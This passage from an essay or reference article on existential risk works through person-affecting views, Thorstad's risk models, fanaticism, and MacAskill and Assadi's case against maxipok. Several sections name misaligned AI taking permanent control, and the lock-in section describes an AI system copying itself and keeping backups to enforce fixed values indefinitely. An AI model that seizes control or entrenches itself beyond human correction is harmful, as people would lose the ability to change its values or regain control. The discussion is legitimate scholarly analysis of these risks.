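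Even if person-affecting views defeat the argument from summing future welfare in the case of extinction, they do not defeat it for every existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill point to futures in which a misaligned AI or a dictator takes permanent control, and a large population would exist with or without the takeover. Most theories count improving those lives as good. Strict person-affecting views do not, because a different history would contain different individuals, so no one in the bad future is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Greaves and MacAskill reject such views as implausible for that reason, and suggest matching people in the two futures one to one and comparing their welfare.

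### Whether a later end is better

Humanity will die out eventually, and whenever that happens, the last generation will suffer the harms of being last. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2002 that, from an impersonal standpoint, it therefore matters little when this happens, provided it is not too soon. He allowed that each generation can have its own reasons to want successors. Total utilitarians answer that a later end means more good lives, but this assumes that more good lives make for a better outcome, which Lenman rejects.

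One reason to care when humanity ends is that some projects take time to complete. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops a remark by Jonathan Bennett, who did not think that possible people's happiness gives us reason to create them but still thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, cities about 5,000 and quantum mechanics about 100, so much of what people could discover is probably still undiscovered. Knutzen argues that science and exploration give us reason to continue the story, while feeding the hungry does not, since that goal matters only if there are people to feed. This account explains why it matters when humanity ends without counting future lives. It gives weaker support for protecting the next billion years, because projects can be completed, abandoned or replaced by trivial ones.

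### Suffering and the lives of animals

Bostrom's assumption that future lives are good on balance is partly an empirical guess. Parfit wrote in 2011 that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen observes that "might" is well short of "will". Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion generally strengthens the case for preventing disasters. This holds if extinction is the worst possible outcome, but if a long future full of torment would be worse, survival is the riskier option and a cautious person could prefer extinction.

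Negative utilitarians go further and rank outcomes only by how much suffering they contain. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that they would have to favour killing everyone painlessly. Mogensen corrects the objection slightly, noting that animals would go on suffering after humans had gone, so the theory favours ending all sentient life. Few philosophers accept negative utilitarianism, but many find a milder asymmetry plausible, on which creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one does not make it better. Since some future lives will certainly be miserable, this asymmetry seems to imply that extinction would be an improvement.

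The inference fails because C is not worse than A in the table above. It assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad overall, which anyone who treats happy lives as neutral has strong reason to deny. Mogensen also gives a more direct example. Suppose we could add either two people with a welfare of 1 each, or one person at −1 and another at 5. Adding the first pair is neutral, and the second pair is plausibly better, so adding the second pair cannot make the world worse, even though it includes a bad life.

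Much the same reasoning undermines David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar concedes that a life of mild pleasure and no pain, say wellbeing of 1 in youth and 1 in old age, is no worse than never existing. But a life with 5 in youth and −1 in old age seems better than that one, so it cannot be worse than never existing either. These replies show only that the asymmetry does not make extinction desirable. Someone who expects most future lives to be miserable can accept all of them without concluding that survival is desirable.

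Animals make it harder to judge whether humanity's survival would be good overall. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people think these birds' lives are not worth living, though some agricultural economists disagree. Populations of wild land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over about four decades. On the total view, this decline counts against humanity if wild animals' lives are good and in its favour if they are bad, which researchers dispute. Some philosophers reply that the best human lives contain goods, such as understanding and autonomy, that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh. This would preserve the case for survival even if the chickens' lives are slightly bad, but it implies that even a trillion trillion such lives would not outweigh those goods. The reply would not help if the animals' lives are terrible rather than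 slightly bad, or if few human lives are good enough to contain these goods.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Bostrom also applied his method to a future of computer-based minds with the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Assuming only a 1% chance that this figure was correct, he valued lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The multiplication gives 10³⁰ (0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰), so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion, but his conclusion would be the same with either figure.

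Critics call this kind of reasoning fanatical because it ranks a minuscule chance of a good enough outcome above any certain good, even saving a billion people today. Unlikely scenarios also dominate the estimates. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01% chance of humans filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future people, so it hardly matters whether the remaining probability goes to a future of a thousand years or a million.

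The simplest reply is that the probabilities need not be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill guess that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut that risk by at least a hundredth. Together these give a reduction of one in 100,000, and safety regulators routinely consider risks of that size. On their lowest estimate of the number of future lives, each $100 spent this way does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025. Both the 0.1% and the hundredth are judgements, and the second has no direct evidence behind it. The probability is also still tiny for an individual donor, since giving $100 changes the risk by only one in a trillion.

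Ignoring small chances also has odd results. Suppose a thousand donors each lower a risk by one in ten million. Under a rule that treats anything below one in a million as zero, each donation is worthless, although together they lower the risk by one in 10,000. Considering the combined effect avoids this, but requires a way to decide whose actions to combine. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may depend on how one treats very small probabilities. This problem is much less serious for the case for action by a government that can shift the risk by one in 100,000 than for an argument based on Bostrom's billionth of a billionth.

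### Effects that nobody can foresee

A change of 10⁻⁸ is also far too small to detect, which leads to another objection, that nobody can tell whether an attempt to help the distant future will help or harm it. Helping someone cross the road may lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel. The problem is harder when there are real arguments on both sides. For example, publishing research on a dangerous virus might speed up vaccines or help someone build a weapon, and there is no reason to think these effects are equal.

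If the evidence allows any estimate from a 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk to a 10⁻⁸ increase, then by Bostrom's calculation, work intended to reduce that risk is worth anywhere from plus 100 million lives to minus 100 million. Assuming a larger future population widens this range but doesn't show which end is closer to the truth.

Greaves and MacAskill respond that ignorance about the far future is not an objection by itself, since expected value is meant to handle uncertainty. They also focus on states that persist once they begin, such as extinction. If humanity dies out this century, we can predict that nobody will be alive in the year 12,000, even though we cannot predict what people living then would want. The long-run effects of extinction are therefore unusually predictable, but this does not make the effects of trying to prevent it equally predictable, and a funder has to judge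 the effects of prevention.

A second answer is that, even if no known project beats the best ways of helping people today, society could pay for research into whether a better one exists, or invest the money until one does. To reject this, a critic must hold that no present option appreciably helps the far future and that further study will almost certainly never find one that does. The answer assumes that later governments and donors will act on the results and that the research itself is safe. Choosing ordinary charity doesn't avoid the problem of judging effects on the far future. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly raise or lower existential risk by enough to matter more than the lives themselves.

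### Reasons that do not add up future lives

Many people who reject Bostrom's calculation still think that extinction would be terrible. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, appealed to a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope for a more just society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Adams thought that we owe this project "some loyalty", and that the continuity of history matters as well as the quality of life at each moment. His view therefore ranks futures differently from the total view. A galaxy of contented minds with no connection to human culture would be an excellent outcome on the total view, but on Adams's view it might be the end of the project.

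Samuel Scheffler examined how much present activities depend on there being a future by asking readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Cancer research would lose much of its point, since cures may take decades, and writing novels or campaigning for reform might too. People care about many things they expect others to carry on, which gives even someone indifferent to unborn people a reason to prevent extinction. But a cancer researcher needs successors for perhaps a century, so this gives them little reason to want humanity to last a billion years. Knutzen adds that Scheffler's account rests on attachment to what people already value, so it supports preserving present culture more than developing it.

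Neither account easily explains what would be wrong with extinction if everyone alive stopped caring about the future and freely agreed to let humanity end, since no living person would have a complaint. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that deliberate extinction would still wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Bostrom similarly suggests a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. The argument is strongest against choosing extinction. It is less clear that a government wrongs dead soldiers by spending too little on asteroid detection, and many of those who made sacrifices were thinking of their children or their country rather than humanity's distant future.

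Philosophers disagree about whether values other than welfare are needed to explain why losing the future would be bad. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, objects that a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, so total happiness cannot explain why losing the utopia would matter so much more. He considers the value of rational activity as an alternative. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, grants that views which add further values look more plausible at first, but concludes that the welfare of future lives alone is the better explanation. The view that adding happy lives is neutral also causes difficulty for appeals to other values. If these neutral additions can cancel good things, a future full of science and art might not count as better than no future, however valuable the science and art are.

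Uncertainty about all these theories gives another reason to avoid extinction. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and should therefore preserve humanity's ability to find out and act on the answer. Survivors could later decide, after long reflection, that humanity should end, but nobody can reverse extinction. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. If people could never recognise a bad future or end it, the expected value would be 0. If they would always recognise a bad future and end it, the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

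This argument needs very little agreement about ethics, so it appeals to people who doubt the total view. Survival keeps open the option of ending a bad future, but the value of that option depends heavily on whether future people are wise enough to recognise such a future and free enough to stop it. If they would manage this only one time in five, the value in the example drops from 50 to 10. The worst futures may also be the hardest to stop, because a regime that can keep billions of people in misery can presumably prevent them from voting to end it. Bostrom therefore wanted humanity to gain knowledge, coordination and technology without corrupting its values, and warned that gaining powerful technology before knowledge and coordination might be fatal.

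## Mathematical models of what reducing the risk is worth

Bostrom's estimate that a tiny cut in risk is worth 100 million lives leaves out later catastrophes. If later centuries are dangerous too, people who survive this one may not last much longer. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) explored this possibility in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model taken from Ord. He concluded that a high level of risk, which people often cite as a reason to work on existential risk, weakens the case for that work unless the risk will soon fall.

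### The same risk in every century

Let v be the value of a century that humanity survives, and let r be the per-century risk, which never changes. Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing that follows one has any value. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

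V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing later. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If it survives, it gets this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth V. Together these come to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r, so the gain is

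fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so one could instead compare cuts of equal size in percentage points. This comparison is less favorable to the pessimist, because a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v, a hundred times more, when it is 0.2%.

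Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because they could hold more people with better lives. Thorstad tried several patterns of growth, in which the Nth century is worth N, N² or N³ times as much as the present one. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%.

| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1v | 0.1v |
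| In proportion to N | 0.5v | 50v |
| In proportion to N² | 4.5v | about 50,000v |
| In proportion to N³ | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes reducing the risk more valuable at any level of risk, but far more so when the risk is low. Growth would be roughly cubic if people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, filling each region as they reached it. Thorstad doubted that anyone should count on such growth, since demographers expect the population to shrink.

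A commenter in an online discussion of an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, raised a more damaging possibility. A civilisation that used much more of the available energy might quickly become a billion times as valuable per century as today's, and then remain so. If that happened next century, a 10% cut in a constant one-in-six risk would be worth 0.1 × 5/6 × 10⁹, or about 83 million v. If it took 50 centuries, the gain would still be about 11,000v. Thorstad replied that he had not modelled this kind of growth and invited the commenter to do so. His low figures for high-risk worlds therefore depend on assuming that no such jump is coming, and anyone who believes in the enormous future populations that Bostrom described will probably reject that assumption.

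Lowering the risk in every century at once does not help much either. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in all centuries is worth 0.56v, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45v.

### A dangerous century followed by safer ones

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Sagan suggested that civilisations generally pass through a "time of perils" when technology first gives them the power to destroy themselves, and that the survivors learn to limit it. Let the risk be r this century and a much smaller number s in each later one. Surviving this century now brings v, followed by a future worth v(1 − s)/s, and together these come to v/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is therefore worth

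fr × v/s = f·r·v/s

If r is one in six, as Ord estimates, and the risk later falls to s = one in 10,000 per century, a 10% cut in r gains 0.1 × 1/6 × 10,000v, or about 167v. If the risk stayed at one in six for ever, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. The two values differ by a factor of r/s, about 1,700, although the present risk and the cut are the same in both cases. In the first case, doubling r doubles the gain, so pessimism about the present strengthens the argument, but only when combined with great optimism about later risk.

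The perils must also end soon. If they last N centuries, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the perilous centuries, which can never exceed fv. The rest is the value of reaching safety, which shrinks by a sixth for every extra century of one-in-six risk. With f at 10% and r at one in six, the formula gives:

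| Later risk per century | 1 century of peril | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.7v | 1.4v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.7v | 13.9v | 3.3v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 167v | 139v | 32v | 0.12v |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

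Work with a low value in the table can still be a good use of money. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. If a century contains ten billion lives and the risk stays at one in six, surviving this century is worth 60 billion lives. The $1 billion then saves 600,000 lives at about $1,700 each, compared with the roughly $4,000 per life implied by their figure for bednets. If later risk falls to one in 10,000, the cost per life drops to about a dollar. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk may be quite valuable at present levels of spending, but disputes that it is astronomically better than the alternatives. If the risk stays at one in six, the work saves about twice as many lives per dollar as bednets, so bednets would rank higher if Greaves and MacAskill's guess were three times too high.

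### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

High estimates of present risk are based mainly on the dangers of new technology. Technology will keep advancing, so the same reasoning could suggest that later centuries will be more dangerous. Anyone who expects the risk to fall steeply needs to explain what would cause that.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Ord described civilisational virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, which humanity as a whole could acquire even if individuals changed little. Thorstad objected that they gave few details about why this should happen soon or how it would make people so much safer. He estimated that a united humanity would have at most about twenty times as strong a reason to prevent a catastrophe as a country with 5% of the world's people, which bears only a twentieth of the loss. Reducing the risk from one in six to one in 10,000 is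 a more than 1,600-fold fall. Twenty times the motivation need not produce exactly a twentyfold fall in risk, but Thorstad is right that nobody has explained how familiar kinds of political progress could reduce it this much.

A more precise argument comes from economics. As societies get richer, each extra bit of consumption matters less to people and their lives become more worth protecting, so they should spend more on safety. Some economists think that pollution follows this pattern, rising and then falling as incomes grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied it to existential risk in 2020, with a growth model in which the risk at time t is

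δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

Here C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of the safety sector, and the exponents ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk and doubling safety output halves it. Aschenbrenner proved that a society that allocates its workers and researchers optimally will drive the risk towards zero if the benefit of extra consumption falls fast enough and consumption does not raise the risk much more strongly than safety work lowers it.

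Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that it fits the risks that worry pessimists most. Consumption causes climate change, but engineered pandemics and dangerous AI come from advances in technology. In the model, those advances also make safety work more productive. Safety research can also create danger. Ord opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, because people could also use them to steer one towards the Earth. The proof also assumes that society allocates its resources well, whereas pessimists complain that it spends far too little on existential risk. Each country would rather let others pay for global safety.

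Settling space would protect humanity from disasters confined to one planet. But on Ord's figures, natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes amount to one in 10,000 per century, so removing them entirely would lower the total risk only from 16.67% to 16.66%. Colonies within the solar system might not stop a hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but people will not spread that widely for millennia. Matthew Rendall, however, argued in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that settlement could lower the risk enough to rescue the case for prevention.

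Many pessimists take seriously the possibility that a powerful AI, or an authority that controls one, might manage all the other risks. Thorstad left out this route to safety, saying that it raised too many questions for one paper. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall considered it possible, if perhaps unlikely. He also distinguished continuing risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from transition risks, which humanity faces once. If people survive the arrival of superhuman AI, much of the danger from it may be over.

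This distinction gives a reason to expect risk to fall even if humanity grows no wiser, but not by enough. Suppose that one-off transitions account for 10 percentage points of this century's one-in-six risk, and that the other 6.7 points, or one in 15, recur in every later century. The value of a 10% cut in this century's risk then rises from 0.1v to 0.1 × 1/6 × 15v = 0.25v. For that value to approach 167v, something must also suppress nearly all the continuing risks.

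Participants in the earlier online discussion disagreed about how surprising a time of perils would be before considering the causes. One pointed out that humanity's long survival makes a high risk in the past very unlikely, so a pessimist already believes that the risk has jumped, and a later fall hardly seems stranger than a permanent rise. Another replied that the risk could also oscillate, drift at random or keep rising, and that a short danger followed by lasting safety is only one possible pattern. The first participant conceded the point about oscillation but still thought that odds of 100,000 to one against a time of perils were unjustified.

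Lasting safety also requires the risk to fall fast enough. If it starts at one in six and halves every century, humanity has about a 70% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If it instead falls to one in 12, then one in 18, then one in 24, and so on, a catastrophe will eventually happen with probability 1, because the sum of these risks grows without limit.

### A small chance that the risk will fall

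The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that even a 1% chance of the time of perils should raise the expected value of prevention. With the figures above, the calculation is 0.01 × 167v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.8v. This is about a hundredth of the value if the time of perils were certain, but 18 times the value under constant risk. Once the time of perils has a probability of s/r, or 0.06%, it contributes as much to the total as constant risk does. This threshold falls as the later risk falls.

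Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answered that nobody is entitled to assume a probability as high as 1% without an argument for it. People can invent endless scenarios with huge stakes, such as everyone in the future having to listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The version of the time of perils that yields very large values combines several claims: risk is now 10–20% per century, it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Thorstad added that advocates use small probabilities repeatedly, to answer doubts about population size and ethics as well as about the perils, and three independent factors of 1% multiply to one in a million.

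Yetter-Chappell responded that 1% was only an illustration and that lasting safety is far more credible than endless carols. He also noted that *High risk, low reward* had called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, which is not enough to make its probability negligible. He is right about that paper. Showing that a hypothesis lacks good support may lower its probability to 5% or 1%, but the case against prevention needs it to be far lower. Thorstad's later point about combining claims could lower it that far, but only if the claims are mostly independent. They may not be, because an institution or technology that lowered the risk ten-thousandfold might well last.

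Rendall thought it reasonable to give a 5–10% chance to some development that ensures long-term survival, though he admitted that this was a subjective judgement. Another of his reasons for expecting the value of the future to fall more slowly than a constant risk implies was that nobody knows what the constant is. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested a rate at least ten times lower, and at 0.01% the chance is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18%, almost all of which comes from the lower rate. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.4%, so accounting for uncertainty about the rate raises the estimated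 chance of long-term survival even if the risk never falls.

### Later risks, other risks and falling populations

Another paper by Thorstad, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), applies similar reasoning to published estimates, starting with Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ in the risk of losing a billion years. This is cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity needs a constant per-century risk of at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). This is about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many advocates give for the present century. Even a very small cut in cumulative risk may therefore require more safety than any generation can arrange for its successors.

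Bostrom's figure is still possible if all the danger is in this century. His scenario has a billion people alive at a time, so v is a billion lives, and a cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/s, or 10/s lives. That is 60 lives if later risk stays at one in six, and 100,000 if it falls to one in 10,000. It reaches Bostrom's 100 million only if later risk practically vanishes. The estimate depends on a forecast of risk in distant centuries that Bostrom's calculation does not mention.

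Thorstad also showed the effect of considering one danger and ignoring the rest. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10¹⁶ life-years. At their highest estimate of the risk, 2% per century, the spending would save 0.02 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹² life-years, at 12.5 cents each.

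If other risks bring the total to 20% per century, someone saved from a pandemic may soon die in another catastrophe. The cost then rises to about $50 per life-year even if the spending lowers biological risk in every century, and to $250 if it lowers the risk only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100. For the lowest-cost end of another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, the cost rises from $18 to about $7,100 under the first assumption and about $35,000 under the second.

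Much of this increase comes from assuming a high total risk. With a total of 1% per century, adding the other dangers barely changes the $18 estimate, although limiting the benefit to this century raises it to about $1,800. Most of the increase would also disappear under the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad largely set aside in this paper. But he is right that a cost estimate for preventing one catastrophe needs an explicit assumption about all the others.

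His remaining criticism concerns the number of future people. Estimates like Bostrom's multiply how long humanity could last by how many people the Earth could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people will have. Women had about 2.3 children on average when Thorstad wrote, down from more than five in 1965, and the average was below two in most rich countries. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if it settles at 1.66 worldwide, only 20–30 billion more people will be born. In that case, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would save at most 300 lives.

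This calculation extends present trends over many centuries, but in that time groups with large families could grow or technology could make raising children easier. Thorstad replied that birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest, and that decades of labour-saving appliances and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will rise to the Earth's capacity, but weaker reasons to think that it will shrink towards nothing without people ever changing their behaviour.

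Even in an optimistic model of space settlement, the speed of population growth matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk with spending it on global health. He assumed that people would start settling the stars within a millennium, moving outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk was worth more if the long-run risk was below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changed only the speed of settlement. He assumed that settlers spend a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on to a star five light years away, so they advance at 0.5% of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk is then worth more only if the long-run risk is below about 0.15% per century. At Tarsney's original threshold of 1.3%, spending on global health is 500 times as valuable.

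If population growth is limited by people's choices, other goals compete with preventing extinction. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, 2025) concludes that in standard population models it is not. One reason, as Thorstad reports, is that a war or famine that kills many people in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. Raising birth rates might also add more lives than protecting a shrinking population would, though this is a benefit only if adding lives makes the world better.

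### Survival and the value of what survives

Thorstad questions how much future there is to save. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) accept that the future may be vast but question whether survival is the only thing about it that people can influence. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, directs all effort aimed at the general good to that one goal. MacAskill and Assadi argue that following this rule is a mistake even for people who care mainly about the long-run future.

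They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. If a future after a catastrophe counts as zero, the action's total effect is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making survival more likely. The rest is the gain from a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

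Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Let a surviving future without the government be worth 100. The survival part is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1, and the trajectory part is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95, yet it is the better choice under maxipok. It would be worth having only if it removed a risk above 5%.

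Those figures apply to a danger that lasts for one century. If terrorists would otherwise pose a 1% risk in every century, and a permanent government would remove it every time, the government would have produced more expected value within about ten centuries. Whether safety is worth a permanent loss of freedom therefore depends on the level of risk in later centuries, as the value of reducing risk did in Thorstad's models. The example still shows that maximising survival and maximising expected value can require different choices.

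Lasting improvements can also be worth as much as prevention when nobody has to choose between freedom and safety. If the risk this century is one in six, cutting it by 10% raises the chance of survival by 1.67 percentage points. Making every surviving future 2% better is worth the same, since 5/6 × 2% = 1.67%. Both are worth 0.1v if the risk stays constant and 167v if it falls to one in 10,000 after this century. Thorstad's argument is therefore no reason to prefer one to the other, because a shorter future reduces the value of both.

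MacAskill had developed this theme in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse and published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025. *Better Futures* argues that a society could survive and seem excellent by ordinary standards but still achieve only a small part of what was possible. If so, there is much to gain besides survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a typical surviving future achieves 10% of the best possible value. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all existential risk would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of the surviving futures would raise it to 16%.

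### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Maxipok would be sound if such improvements were impossible. The assumption that would justify it, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, is that almost all likely futures have a value close to either zero or some very high level, and that no action can give them a value in between. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into good and bad.

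One defence holds that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually converge on the best kind of society. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator who rules the world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments for fear of being persuaded. Defenders of convergence could reply that people soon run out of selfish uses for wealth, so a very rich society will spend nearly all its resources on moral aims, even if people care about these only a little. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as wanting to be richer than everyone else. Moral aims can also be mistaken. People might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

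A near-best future might instead be easy to reach because value has an upper limit. Many people would feel a hundred billion free and happy people on a healthy planet is nearly as good as a future can get. Few would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a small chance of something better. This supports Dichotomy only if the limit is low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that today's world does not.

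MacAskill and Assadi's stronger objection is that suffering seems to have no matching limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if the best future is worth about as much as one happy solar system, the worst is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny chance of the worst future would then make survival undesirable on balance. Someone who held this view would have reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of following maxipok. One participant in an online discussion of the paper doubted that such hells are likely, since people in unbearable misery could end their lives. But captors could prevent suicide, and would have a motive to if they were creating the suffering deliberately.

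The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly all other likely uses. A future that misses the best use would then be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi find the evidence mixed and remain undecided. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Most people would probably prefer ten years as good as their best moments to three days of the greatest possible bliss followed by almost ten years of neutral experience. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so this preference suggests that the bliss is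 less than about a thousand times as good as their best moments, though people may be unable to imagine it.

Even if the best use of the future's resources is thousands of times better, different groups could share them. If one group controls 30% and uses it in the best way while the others achieve almost nothing, the future reaches about 30% of its potential value, which is neither near-best nor near-worthless. Helping that group gain another 1% of the resources would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. This reply seems decisive to me only if there are few groups. A participant in the online discussion noted that if thousands of groups divide the resources, their differences will average out, so most futures will have similar total value and the main task will be to survive until the division.

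MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should expect at least some futures of middling value. They acknowledge that this argument is incomplete, because the stakes might be much higher if Dichotomy is true, and that possibility could dominate the calculation. They reply that the same method would give still more weight to ever more extreme theories, which again raises the problem of fanaticism.

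### Lock-in as a rival target

Trajectory changes matter in the long run only if they last. Someone could accept that futures vary continuously in value but think that every event short of extinction, even a world war or a global dictatorship, will eventually stop making a difference. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this view would support only preventing the end of civilisation, a narrower goal than maxipok. If AI systems killed or displaced humans but continued a civilisation of their own, something that originated with humanity would survive, so on this view preventing an AI takeover would be a much lower priority.

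They also expect some changes to last. They think lock-in, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become fixed so that later generations cannot change them, is at least as likely this century as extinction. AI with general abilities at or above the human level could cause it. Human officials die and change their minds, but an AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check each copy against the original. Space settlement could also cause lock-in. If the distances between stars make a settled star system easy to defend, whoever claims it first may keep it, and preserve their values there, indefinitely.

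An event that is temporary at first can have permanent effects. A dictator might seize power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and acquire advanced AI before those run out. MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying irreversible decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space or by requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically. Where lock-in will happen anyway, they would try to improve it by spreading power among more countries and companies and by encouraging moral debate beforehand. They call for work on any "grand challenge", meaning an event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

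Critics doubted that lock-in would be so firm. An AI system that keeps learning may come to understand its original goals differently, and even a system with fixed goals might sometimes act at random in ways that let people escape its control. If these doubts are right, they also count against a long period of safety after a time of perils. Keeping the risk at one in 10,000 for thousands of centuries would probably require institutions or technologies that last as long. Anyone who relies on such stability to argue that survival is valuable has to accept that it could also preserve bad values.

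Many of the worst lock-ins are existential catastrophes by definition. One participant in the discussion thought most of them are, because a lasting departure from the best path would usually leave less than a tenth of the value. On that view, Dichotomy is roughly right despite exceptions, and preventing existential catastrophe would include most of the important work on lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi's world government, with its 5% loss, would be unusual. Nobody has good evidence about how large the losses from lock-in would typically be.

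The same participant objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, as Bostrom had said, so a few counterexamples cannot refute it. A rule of thumb fails only if another usable rule gives better results. MacAskill and Assadi propose avoiding harmful lock-in and improving any that occurs, but they have not shown that people who followed this advice would do more good than people who simply tried to prevent catastrophes. Another commenter observed that agreement would also be much harder to reach, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but still disagree about which values or institutions should become permanent.

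## The historical record of survival, collapse and recovery

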